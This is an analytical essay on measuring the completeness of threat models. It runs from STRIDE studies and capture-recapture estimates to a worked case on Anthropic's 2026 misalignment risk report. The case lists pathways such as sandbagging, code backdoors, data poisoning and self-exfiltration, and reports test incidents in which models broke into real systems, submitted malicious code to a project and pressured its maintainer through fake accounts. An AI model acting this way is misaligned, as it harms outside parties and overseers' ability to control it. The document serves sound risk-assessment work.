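Categories can cover every possible threat and still be of little use. For example, every threat is either listed or unlisted, however good the threat model is, so this split doesn't help a team find the unlisted ones. An exhaustive split is more useful when each category suggests where to look. Harms can be split into those that someone intended and those that no one did, and a team looking for unintended harms might ask office workers about their mistakes and learn about contracts sent to the wrong person.

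Developers and regulators most need to know whether the harm missing from a threat model is small enough for the decision they face. This is the hardest claim to support, because it concerns harms that nobody has described. A developer can sometimes limit such harms without identifying them. Suppose it releases the email assistant to 1,000 users and lets each send 20 messages a day to strangers. If the limit works, no unlisted kind of email fraud can involve more than 20,000 such messages a day. That may make the threat model complete enough to justify a trial, but not a release to 100 million people. The limit also does not prevent other harms, such as a leak of the user's mailbox.

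### What students missed with STRIDE

Researchers can measure how much a team missed if they have an answer key, which is a list of the threats they consider correct. Precision is the share of the team's threats that are in the key. Recall is the share of the key's threats that the team found. If the key has 50 threats and a team lists 25, of which 20 are in the key, precision is 20/25, or 80%, and recall is 20/50, or 40%. Recall measures completeness, but it doesn't count threats that both the team and the key missed.

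In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2013), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science who used STRIDE in 14 teams. Ten of the teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue that breaks STRIDE's categories down into specific threats. They started in a four-hour supervised session, then had about ten days to finish at home. The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours each on the work.

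The average team found 21 correct threats, listed 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81, but average recall was 0.36. The other four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their results were slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more. The students mostly rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues concluded from the questionnaires and conversations at the final exams that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to find more. A team's confidence in its own list is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

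The participants were students, so experienced professionals might do better. However, the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most.

The answer key is a more serious limitation. Two of the researchers wrote it by deciding which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system. When they marked the first ten teams' reports independently, they disagreed about fewer than 4% of the threats. This shows that they applied the key consistently, but not that the key was complete. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that found a real threat outside the catalogue would have lost precision and gained no recall. Researchers using a similar key for the email assistant could mark fraud by a paying user as a mistake.

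### How AI tools compare

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, checked the output of two threat modelling tools against known security flaws rather than an expert's list of threats. They used two applications deliberately built with flaws, a cloud application with 7 known flaws and a practice banking application with 63. They gave the tools diagrams and descriptions of each application but not the list of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether each tool had produced at least one threat that described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

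Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 flaws in its best configuration. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, covered 39, but none of the ten in the bank's AI customer support. The best versions of ThreMoLIA covered all ten of those.

This kind of key has the advantage that everyone can agree the flaws exist. But the comparison favoured ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its score of 65 included the combined output of two configurations on the practice bank, where single configurations covered 46 to 54 flaws. Adamov's team also did not count false positives, so a tool could have listed hundreds of irrelevant threats without lowering its score. And the key contained only flaws in the applications themselves, so it would have left out threats such as a customer laundering money through a secure bank.

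AI tools did worse when researchers compared them with people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six AI tools had produced for two applications involving biometric authentication, such as face recognition. It compared them with four answer keys representing the results of novice and expert human threat modellers. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to those people had listed, but the tools performed poorly overall and were weakest on expert-level threats. The researchers used software to match threats by meaning, so some of the apparent misses may be differences in wording.

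The two studies do not contradict each other, because a tool can be good at spotting conditions that lead to known types of flaw and still miss what an expert would notice about a particular system. The studies also used different tools and AI models, and newer models may do better on both tests.

Scoring a tool against an incomplete list of known threats can make the tool look less accurate than it is. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three AI models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models also suggested plausible threats that were not on the list, which a scorer who followed the list strictly would count as errors.

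An answer key can also make a tool look perfect if the key consists of that tool's own findings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares tools for finding flaws in code, using the findings of the security company Snyk's own scanner as the answer key. The scanner therefore scores 100% on every type of flaw. Measured against the same key, one configuration of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found all the flaws of some types and none of others. These scores show where the two tools disagree, but the scanner's 100% is not evidence that it found every flaw.

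The instructions given to an AI tool also affect what it finds. Mollaeefar's team attributed differences in performance about equally to prompting and to the underlying model's ability. *ThreatForest* (2026) cites a separate evaluation on real cloud systems whose results also varied substantially with prompting. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) reports that several AI agents working together could produce more accurate and comprehensive lists of privacy threats. A developer that says an AI tool checked its threat model should therefore state which AI model it used, what instructions it gave and how many times it ran the tool.

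Precision and recall don't measure whether anyone can act on a list of threats. Verreydt and colleagues found that one tool had listed an instruction to log all authentication attempts as a threat, although it is a safeguard. They suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a possible fix, explains why the threat matters, and is specific to the system. "An attacker may steal data" could match several entries in an answer key for the email assistant but would not help an engineer decide what to change.

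### A completeness score of 0.93

A completeness score can be mistaken for a measure of recall. In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Karagjaur (2025) used a review of 45 sources to build a general threat model with 24 kinds of attack. He or she then applied it to Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight AI model, and reported a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.

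The score counts types of asset, not threats. Karagjaur's threat model divides an AI system into seven types of asset, including the AI model, the hardware that runs it and the system that trains it. Karagjaur looked for a counterpart to each type in the documentation or code for Mistral Small, and gave 1 for a full counterpart, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Six types scored 1 and the training system scored 0.5, for a total of 6.5/7, or about 0.93.

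Karagjaur therefore measured the threat model against its own list of assets, so the score can't show that nothing is missing from the list. If Mistral Small had an important component that was not on the list, the score would still be 0.93. If Karagjaur had deleted the training system from the list, the score would have risen to a perfect 6/6.

The training system lost half a point because Karagjaur found no documentation of how Mistral trained the model, only of how customers can adapt it. The thesis then treats threats to the training system as inapplicable, even though Mistral must have had such a system. The analysis therefore omits real threats because public information was lacking.

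The score is some evidence that the seven asset types fit a real product, which was part of what Karagjaur wanted to test. It does not mean that the threat model contained 93% of the threats to Mistral Small.

### Estimating the threats that nobody found

A developer has no complete list of a new product's threats to check its model against, but it can compare the threats that two teams find. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, then catch another batch. If two-thirds of the new batch have marks, the biologists probably marked about two-thirds of all the fish.

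Suppose two teams separately analyse the email assistant. The figures in this example are invented. Team A lists 24 threats, Team B lists 18, and 12 threats appear on both lists. Team A therefore found two-thirds of Team B's threats. If it also found two-thirds of all the threats, the total is 24 divided by two-thirds, or 36. The general formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of threats on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. This gives N = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36. The teams have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different threats, so about 6 are missing.

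This estimate is very uncertain because the lists are so short. A version of the formula for small numbers, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives a total of about 35.5 threats, with an approximate 95% interval from 28 to 43. Since the teams have found 30 threats, the number missing could plausibly be anything from 0 to 13.

Now suppose that the teams used the same checklist and 16 threats appear on both lists. The original formula gives an estimated total of 24 × 18 / 16 = 27, and the teams have found 26 between them, which suggests that their combined list is nearly complete. This estimate may be too low, because the checklist may have drawn both teams towards the same threats and away from others. The formula gives the same answer whether the teams agree because they were thorough or because they share blind spots.

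As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be found. Threats rarely meet this condition, because some are obvious and others take unusual knowledge to find. If both teams find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones, the overlap will be large and the estimated total too low.

Adamov's results can be used to test the method on a case with a known answer. Two configurations of ThreMoLIA covered 54 and 52 of the practice bank's flaws, and their merged output covered 58. If the merged output kept everything from both, the overlap was 54 + 52 − 58 = 48, and the formula estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 flaws. Anyone without the answer key would conclude that the merged output missed at most one flaw, but it missed five. The configurations used the same tool and underlying AI model, so it is not surprising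 that they missed some of the same flaws.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture more thoroughly on a different problem. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions the agents had taken. A separate record gave the true total. In the main test, Theodoro interrupted two sets of logs at the same time, so both lost records from the same period. With those logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. With a method that also used a record of what the agents had changed by the end, it did so in 269. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs because of technical faults.

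The simultaneous interruption acted much like a shared checklist, because both logs missed the same things. Adding a different kind of evidence helped a lot, but only under certain conditions. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final record could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so someone who saw only the estimate would have had no warning.

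The choice of teams can make the estimate too high as well as too low. If a STRIDE team lists 24 threats and a team of fraud investigators lists 18, only 2 threats might appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 216 threats, mainly because the teams were looking for different things. Using such different teams helps find more threats, but it makes the estimate of how many remain unreliable.

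Mistaken threats can also inflate the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains in a discussion of the method. Suppose 4 of the threats that only Team B listed in the original example are mistakes. Team B then has 14 real threats, so the estimated total falls from 36 to 28 and the estimated number missing falls from 6 to 2.

Someone must also decide which of the two teams' threats are the same. One team might write "a thief reads the user's mail", and the other "an attacker uses a stolen key". If a reviewer counts these as one threat, the overlap rises and the estimated total falls. Theodoro could match most log records by identification number, but threats don't have such numbers. A developer that uses capture-recapture should therefore have someone outside both teams match the threats, and report how the estimate changes when the matching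 is more or less strict.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of undiscovered defects since the early 1990s, and dependence between inspectors is a known weakness there too. A small overlap between lists of threats is a good reason to keep looking, or at least to find out why the lists differ, but a large overlap is only a weak reason to stop.

### Practical checks

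The simplest practical check is to compare the threat model with a risk taxonomy. For each entry in the taxonomy, the team can record which pathway covers it or why they left it out. The team should make its own list first, so that the taxonomy doesn't limit what people think of. It should also use more than one source, since developers' and researchers' lists can both contain little about fraud.

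Ziosi and colleagues report that risk taxonomies are increasingly available, but that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Even a basic comparison of a threat model with a taxonomy would therefore improve on common practice. But taxonomies, like catalogues of past attacks, offer little help with unprecedented harms.

Counting categories can also make a threat model look more complete than it is. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "coverage score" as the number of its six threat categories in which an automated tool triggers a failure, so one failure in each category is enough for the maximum score. With a single category for fraud, a developer of the email assistant could test one fake invoice and count fraud as covered without considering a scammer who writes to a victim for weeks.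 Comparing individual pathways would avoid this mistake.

A second team can find threats missing from both the original list and the taxonomy. The large differences between Scandariato's student teams suggest that adding one could be well worth the effort. The second team should finish its own list before reading the original, and preferably use a method with a different starting point.

Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system itself, can expose an attack pathway that nobody could have predicted from a diagram. For example, testers might find that an assistant treats text in a calendar invitation as a command. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red-teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack. But red-teaming usually happens late, once a working system exists, and testers tend to look for what the developer asked them to find.

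The success rate of these attacks doesn't measure completeness. If testers send the email assistant 200 messages with hidden instructions and it obeys 3 of them, the success rate is 1.5%. The developer learns something about hidden instructions from this, but nothing about fraud. If testers find a pathway that isn't in the threat model, the developer should add it and look for related ones, because fixing only that one may leave others open.

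A developer could also test its own team, using an approach like Adamov's, by building a practice version of the email assistant with known problems and measuring how many the team finds. People outside the team should write the list of problems, and it should include harms such as fraud and messages sent to the wrong person, as well as security flaws. A low score would be a strong warning that the team's threat model of the real product may be incomplete. A high score would show that the team can find those kinds of problem in the practice system, but not that it found everything in the real product.

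### When to stop looking

Teams often stop when a session produces no new threats. That is a reasonable time to end a meeting, but the lack of new threats is weak evidence that the model is complete, because the members may be tired or may have run out of only the ideas that their method suggests.

AI tools can stop too early as well. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well AI models find security flaws in computer code. In C files, one version of Meta's Llama found 94% of the flaws when each file contained one, but only 46% when each contained nine. Nearly everything it reported was correct. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) describes the same problem in a set of 20,000 files. Code review is a different task from threat modelling, and newer models may be less prone to stopping early, but the result shows that a short, accurate list can still be far from complete.

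A stronger rule would depend on fresh reviewers. Suppose several people independently review the email assistant's threat model, and none finds a threat that would change a test, a safeguard or the release decision. If each reviewer has the same chance p of finding such a threat, the chance that k reviewers all find nothing is (1 − p)^k. Even if p were 45%, five reviewers would all find nothing about 5% of the time. After five clean reviews, the next reviewer could therefore still have a substantial chance of finding such a threat.

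It would take 29 clean reviews to bring that upper limit below 10%. If each review took 69 hours, the average expert time in the KU Leuven study, the total would be about 2,000 hours. Reviewing a threat model might be quicker than building one, but few developers would pay for 29 reviews. The calculation would also apply only to reviewers with similar knowledge, so 29 security engineers could all miss a threat that a fraud investigator would notice.

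Developers should therefore choose a stopping rule before they start, and it should require reviews from different kinds of reviewer. For the email assistant, the rule might require that a security engineer, a fraud investigator and an office worker each find no new threats, and that the developer record a decision on every entry in two taxonomies. The developer would resume the search after an incident, a near miss or a new feature such as access to bank accounts. It could also release the assistant in stages, starting with strict limits on messages to strangers and searching again before relaxing them.

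## A worked case: Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an argument that one of its threat models was sufficient. The threat model concerns misalignment, roughly, an AI system acting in ways its developer would reject. Anthropic had published earlier versions in October 2025 and February 2026, so outsiders can see how the list of pathways changed, how reviewers judged the analysis and how well it anticipated a series of accidents in 2026.

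### From nine pathways to eight

In a pilot report on "sabotage risk", Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company began with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. For each of nine pathways to catastrophe, Anthropic then stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's chances of detecting trouble, and other factors.

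Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability, because its staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

Of the nine pathways Anthropic considered, it was least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to damage the company. It also considered this pathway the furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focused on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, listed the other eight pathways but not this one. It is reasonable for a report on catastrophes to leave out a pathway that is remote from catastrophe. But readers couldn't tell from the February list alone that Anthropic had recently considered a ninth pathway and found it the hardest to rule out.

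In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used six pathways and a category for others, and rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight pathways again, all of which were already in the pilot, although Claude's abilities had changed a good deal in the meantime. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

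A stable list may mean that the pilot team did thorough work. It may also mean that each team started from the previous team's list and so could easily have missed the same threats.

Anthropic changed the scope more than the list. In February it included inadvertent sabotage through an AI's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August it counted only harm from misaligned computation. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's definition of that term and mostly welcomes it. The definition covers processing that could affect a model's output and that a reasonable person with full knowledge would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. An honest mistake does not qualify. If an AI agent deleted the results of a safety experiment because it misread a folder name, the loss could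 have fallen within the February scope but not the August one.

### Three parts of the expected harm

The August report deals with three sources of catastrophe: misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to expect, after safeguards, from misaligned computation in two models. One is Claude Mythos 5, and the other is an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic divides this harm into three parts, which can be written as:

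Total = L + U + E

Here L is the harm that unintended misalignment causes through a listed pathway, and U is the harm it causes through an unlisted one. E is harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system deliberately engineered.

The list has these eight pathways:

1. Diffuse sandbagging: the AI quietly makes less than its full effort across safety research.
2. Targeted undermining of safety research: the AI sabotages particular projects.
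3. Code backdoors: the AI plants hidden weaknesses in software for future misaligned models to use.
4. Poisoned training data: the AI corrupts the data from which future models will learn.
5. Self-exfiltration: the AI copies itself to outside computers and operates there on its own.
6. Persistent rogue deployment: the AI keeps running inside the developer's systems without permission.
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers.
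8. Undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic analyses L in the most detail. It separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from two kinds of severe misalignment it may not know about. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances. For each, the risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. To use invented figures, if there is a 2% chance of misalignment that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of that harm, the risk is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2 units.

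Nobody can work out U in this way, because nobody can say how much harm an undescribed pathway would do or which safeguards would stop it. Yet U becomes a larger share of the total as the company reduces the rest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that L is 8, U is 2 and E is 1, so that U is less than a fifth of the total. If Anthropic's safeguards cut L to 1, U makes up half.

### The reasons for Claim 7

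Anthropic makes its case in eight numbered claims. It uses Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", to argue that U is low. It uses Claim 8 to argue that E is low, because engineering misalignment without being detected would be difficult and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe that way.

Anthropic supports Claim 7 in two ways. Its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways are the ones they could identify. For each pathway, they also argue that it is unlikely, or that the company would detect the problem and limit the harm in time.

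The second reason is really about L. Even if Anthropic is right that the listed pathways carry little risk, this is evidence about unlisted pathways only if they resemble the listed ones. Mowshowitz finds the same step throughout Anthropic's reasoning, where the company takes the clearest or strongest version of a danger, argues that it is unlikely, and infers that the danger as a whole is unlikely. The inference fails if a less obvious version is easier to carry out.

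Anthropic gives about two pages to Claim 7 and about twelve to Claim 3, which is that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its section on limitations has four headings: models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes; their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow; they might recognise tests more often than the company believes; and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. All four are reasons why the company might have misjudged the models, and none is about a pathway missing from its threat modelling.

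Other parts of the case depend on Claim 7. Anthropic concentrates on self-exfiltration and rogue deployment when it assesses irreversible harm from its own use of its models, and Mowshowitz notes that it refers back to Claim 7 for part of the reasoning. A gap in the list could therefore make the estimate of L wrong as well as that of U.

The claim covers only catastrophes involving models that already exist, including ways those models might corrupt later ones. In February, Anthropic said it expected to publish a new risk report every three to six months. "Sufficient" therefore means something like "good enough for the decisions of the next few months", which is easier to defend than a claim about AI in general.

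### What kind of completeness it shows

People can mean four different things when they call a threat model complete, and Claim 7 does better on some than on others.

| Meaning of "complete" | Does Claim 7 establish it? |
|---|---|
| The team considered every item on a reference list | No. The argument starts from the pathways Anthropic's staff could identify, rather than from an outside taxonomy |
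| The team examined every part of the system | Only in part. The pathways concern AI developers, governments and an AI that escapes, but none concerns ordinary customers such as banks or hospitals |
| The categories cover every possibility | Yes, for harm from misalignment. Any such harm is engineered, or it comes through a listed or an unlisted pathway |
| The harm left out is too small to affect the decision | Anthropic asserts this, but its evidence is indirect |

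Covering every possibility is the least informative of these, because anyone can divide pathways into listed and unlisted ones. Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity. The decomposition is still somewhat useful, because Anthropic has to defend a judgement about U in public and readers can see where that judgement enters the total.

The sum also excludes harm from honest mistakes, so U doesn't include it either. Mowshowitz passes on an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI is careless when it launches a group of assistant programs or trains a new model. The first AI may not be misaligned under Anthropic's definition, but its carelessness can produce something that is. An analyst would have to decide whether the sum includes that pathway.

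### Eight questions seen in advance

Mowshowitz considers the list useful and even necessary, but he rejects Claim 7. He borrows an idea from machine learning, the held-out test set, a group of examples that developers keep out of training so that they can estimate how well a system will handle new cases. Anthropic already knew about the eight pathways when it worked out how to deal with them, so its success against them is little evidence that it could deal with a ninth.

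On this view, Claim 7 means only that its authors thought hard. That is better than nothing, but people are poor judges of what they have missed. The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues observed missed most of the threats in the answer key without realising it.

Several of Anthropic's general claims apply to every pathway, which is a better reply than citing its own diligence. For example, if current models cannot carry out a long plan without leaving visible traces, they cannot secretly follow any pathway, listed or not.

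This reply has some force, but Anthropic's own pilot shows its limits. In the pilot, the company said its general points offered significant reassurance about most of the pathways but were not sufficient on their own, so it also examined the pathways one by one. An unlisted pathway gets only the general points. Anthropic would therefore have to show that these points have since become strong enough to stand alone. At least one of them, that the models are unreliable at long tasks, is becoming harder to maintain as the models' abilities grow.

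The reply works worst for harm from one-off actions. In the pilot, Anthropic also said its evidence was less reassuring about such harm than about pathways that need long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, for which it called the evidence strongly reassuring.

Anthropic could test the objection by asking a group that has not seen the eight pathways to write its own list, then checking whether the existing safeguards would stop any new pathways on it. If they would stop nearly all of them, Anthropic would have evidence that U is small. If the group found a serious pathway that no safeguard addressed, Anthropic would have learned of it with little effort.

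### What the reviewers did

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and the research organisation METR reviewed the pilot. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them to comment on whether it was right to remove them. Anthropic then edited the report in coordination with the reviewers, to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add safeguards. In its response, Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews but did not share every concern.

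Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, and METR (2026) reviewed that too. According to METR, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk for each pathway and estimates how strong each factor is. This format lets a reviewer challenge one factor without disputing the whole verdict, but it also directs the reviewer's attention to the pathways Anthropic has listed.

METR openly criticised a different part of the February *Risk Report*, on the danger that AI might automate research and development, which Anthropic had rated as very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. They expected Anthropic to revise the text, so they published one review of the report as they had received it and a second that took account of the expected changes.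 METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review. This is good practice for any reviewer whose comments lead to changes, because readers who saw only the second review might not realise how much the original report had needed correcting.

METR had much less information for its review of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. Because METR relied only on the report, it could learn which other pathways Anthropic's staff had considered and rejected only if they had recorded them there.

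Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the August report. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that the company's training might improve a model's results on alignment tests more than it improves the model's safety. This criticism is about the evidence behind an estimate, so it would matter even if the list of pathways were perfect. An AI's criticism of such a document deserves more weight than its approval, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

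These reviews improved the wording and exposed weak arguments, but none led to a new pathway on the published list. This is roughly the result to expect when reviewers comment on a finished list.

### The accidents of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 came closer to a held-out test, because nobody at Anthropic chose them. Models from several developers entered real computer systems during tests run by those developers or by others.

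Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

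Anthropic did not notice these incidents when they happened. Mowshowitz stresses that it found them only in a large review of past records, which it began after events at OpenAI. Its first scan missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on the argument that staff would notice if something went badly wrong, so the delay is relevant to the August rating even though the damage was limited.

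The events at OpenAI ended in a break-in at the website Hugging Face. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the company's agents were trying to do. He considers this a clear case of misalignment in a high-stakes setting, although nobody would describe it as a plot against safety research.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

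The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident with Claude Mythos 5 in July. The institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The table compares each accident with the nearest entry in a threat model or framework that the developer had published.

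| Accident | Nearest published entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own tests | Self-exfiltration, or undermining research at other AI developers | Excluded by scope: the models were pursuing test tasks, and the harm fell far short of catastrophe |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Cyberattack thresholds in the Preparedness Framework | Ability covered, but testing mostly out of scope: only models at the Critical threshold needed safeguards during development |
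| Meta's test | A scenario in which an AI breaks into a corporate network without human help | Steps covered, but with a different purpose: the scenario ends in theft or a ransom demand |
| Google's test | Google DeepMind's threshold for advanced cyber threats | Ability covered as a help to attackers, rather than as a danger during tests |
| The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Excluded by scope: the target was an outsider's project, and the listed pathway requires a different purpose |

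Some of these verdicts are debatable. A generous reader could count Meta's scenario as full coverage, since it describes the most important steps. But a team that read it would probably prepare for criminals using a stolen or released model, and would have less reason to check the network settings of its own test.

None of the five accidents can be classed as "listed, but rated wrongly", because that would require a published rating. When SaferAI examined twelve companies' frameworks at the end of 2025, it found no probability or severity scores for their risk models. Anthropic has since published ratings in words, but not for this pathway.

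A short entry would have covered the missing pathway. The thing to protect is other people's computers, the source is a model under test, and the pathway is an unintended connection between the test environment and the outside world. The assumption is that the model will carry on with its task when it meets a real system, and the harm is a break-in. This entry is easy to write with hindsight, but a team that applied the guideword "other than" from a hazard and operability study to the phrase "no internet access" would have had a fair chance of writing it beforehand.

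Anthropic can fairly answer that break-ins on this scale do not refute a claim about catastrophes. But they weaken some of its premises. In August, the company argued that outside organisations' use of its models was less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use, partly because outsiders tend to use the models more cautiously. The British test involved outside use with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

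The accidents also show how a scope based on intentions can mislead. All eight pathways describe things a hostile AI might do on purpose, and Mowshowitz finds the villainy that many of them require almost cartoonish. In the accidents, a model did the damage by trying too hard to finish its assigned task. A company that searches mainly for plots may underrate recklessness, which needs no long-term plan and may involve no concealment.

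### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the August report two weeks after it first disclosed the accidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. It did not reach the new rating by adding up the risks from the eight pathways. Mowshowitz notes that these do not deal directly with cybersecurity, so the accidents affected the overall rating without being counted under any pathway. Lowering its confidence was sensible, because a company that has just learned it can miss a break-in should be less sure of anything it inferred from not having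 noticed one.

But "very low" was hard to defend even before the allowance for uncertainty. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and as Mowshowitz points out, the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. The same applies to Claim 7, which also puts its part of the risk at "low". There would be no contradiction if the terms covered broad, overlapping ranges, but Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He would lean towards "medium" himself, although he agrees that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely.

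The same report contains a clearer example of a listed pathway with a mistaken rating. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and it named automatic filters among the protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August disclosure that the filters had not been running on a large body of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic then retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". Adding pathways to the list would not have prevented this error, because the pathway was already there and somebody needed to check that the filters were on.

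Anthropic changed its practice as well as its ratings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it paused higher-risk training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed most of them with additional checks. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends, a source of danger that is not among the eight pathways.

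## Checking whether a threat model is accurate

A pathway in a threat model can be wrong in three ways. Its steps may not match how the harm happens, its assumptions about attackers, access or safeguards may be false, or its estimates may be too high or too low. Anthropic, for example, made a false assumption about safeguards when it counted on bioweapon filters that were off for many conversations. The table gives invented examples for the email assistant's fraud pathway.

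| Error | What the threat model contains | What really happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | The fraudster asks for money by email | The fraudster moves the victim to phone calls before asking | A monitor for payment requests in email finds nothing |
| False assumption | Fraudsters open new accounts | Fraudsters take over the accounts of long-standing customers | Strict limits on new accounts stop very few of them |
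| Bad estimate | One conversation in 1,000 ends in a payment | One in 200 does | The developer expects a fifth of the true losses |

A team should check the steps first, because even an exact estimate is useless if it describes a step that criminals skip.

### Checking steps and assumptions

People who have investigated a crime or been its victims can often tell whether a description of it is realistic, but experts may disagree about basic facts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, brought cybersecurity experts together to discuss ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some thought the main barrier for new criminals was getting into an established gang, rather than technical skill. One gang, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone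 with old published code. One objection was that a gang needs a name victims recognise as a credible threat. If admission is the main barrier, a threat model in which AI creates new gangs by teaching people to code contains a wrong step.

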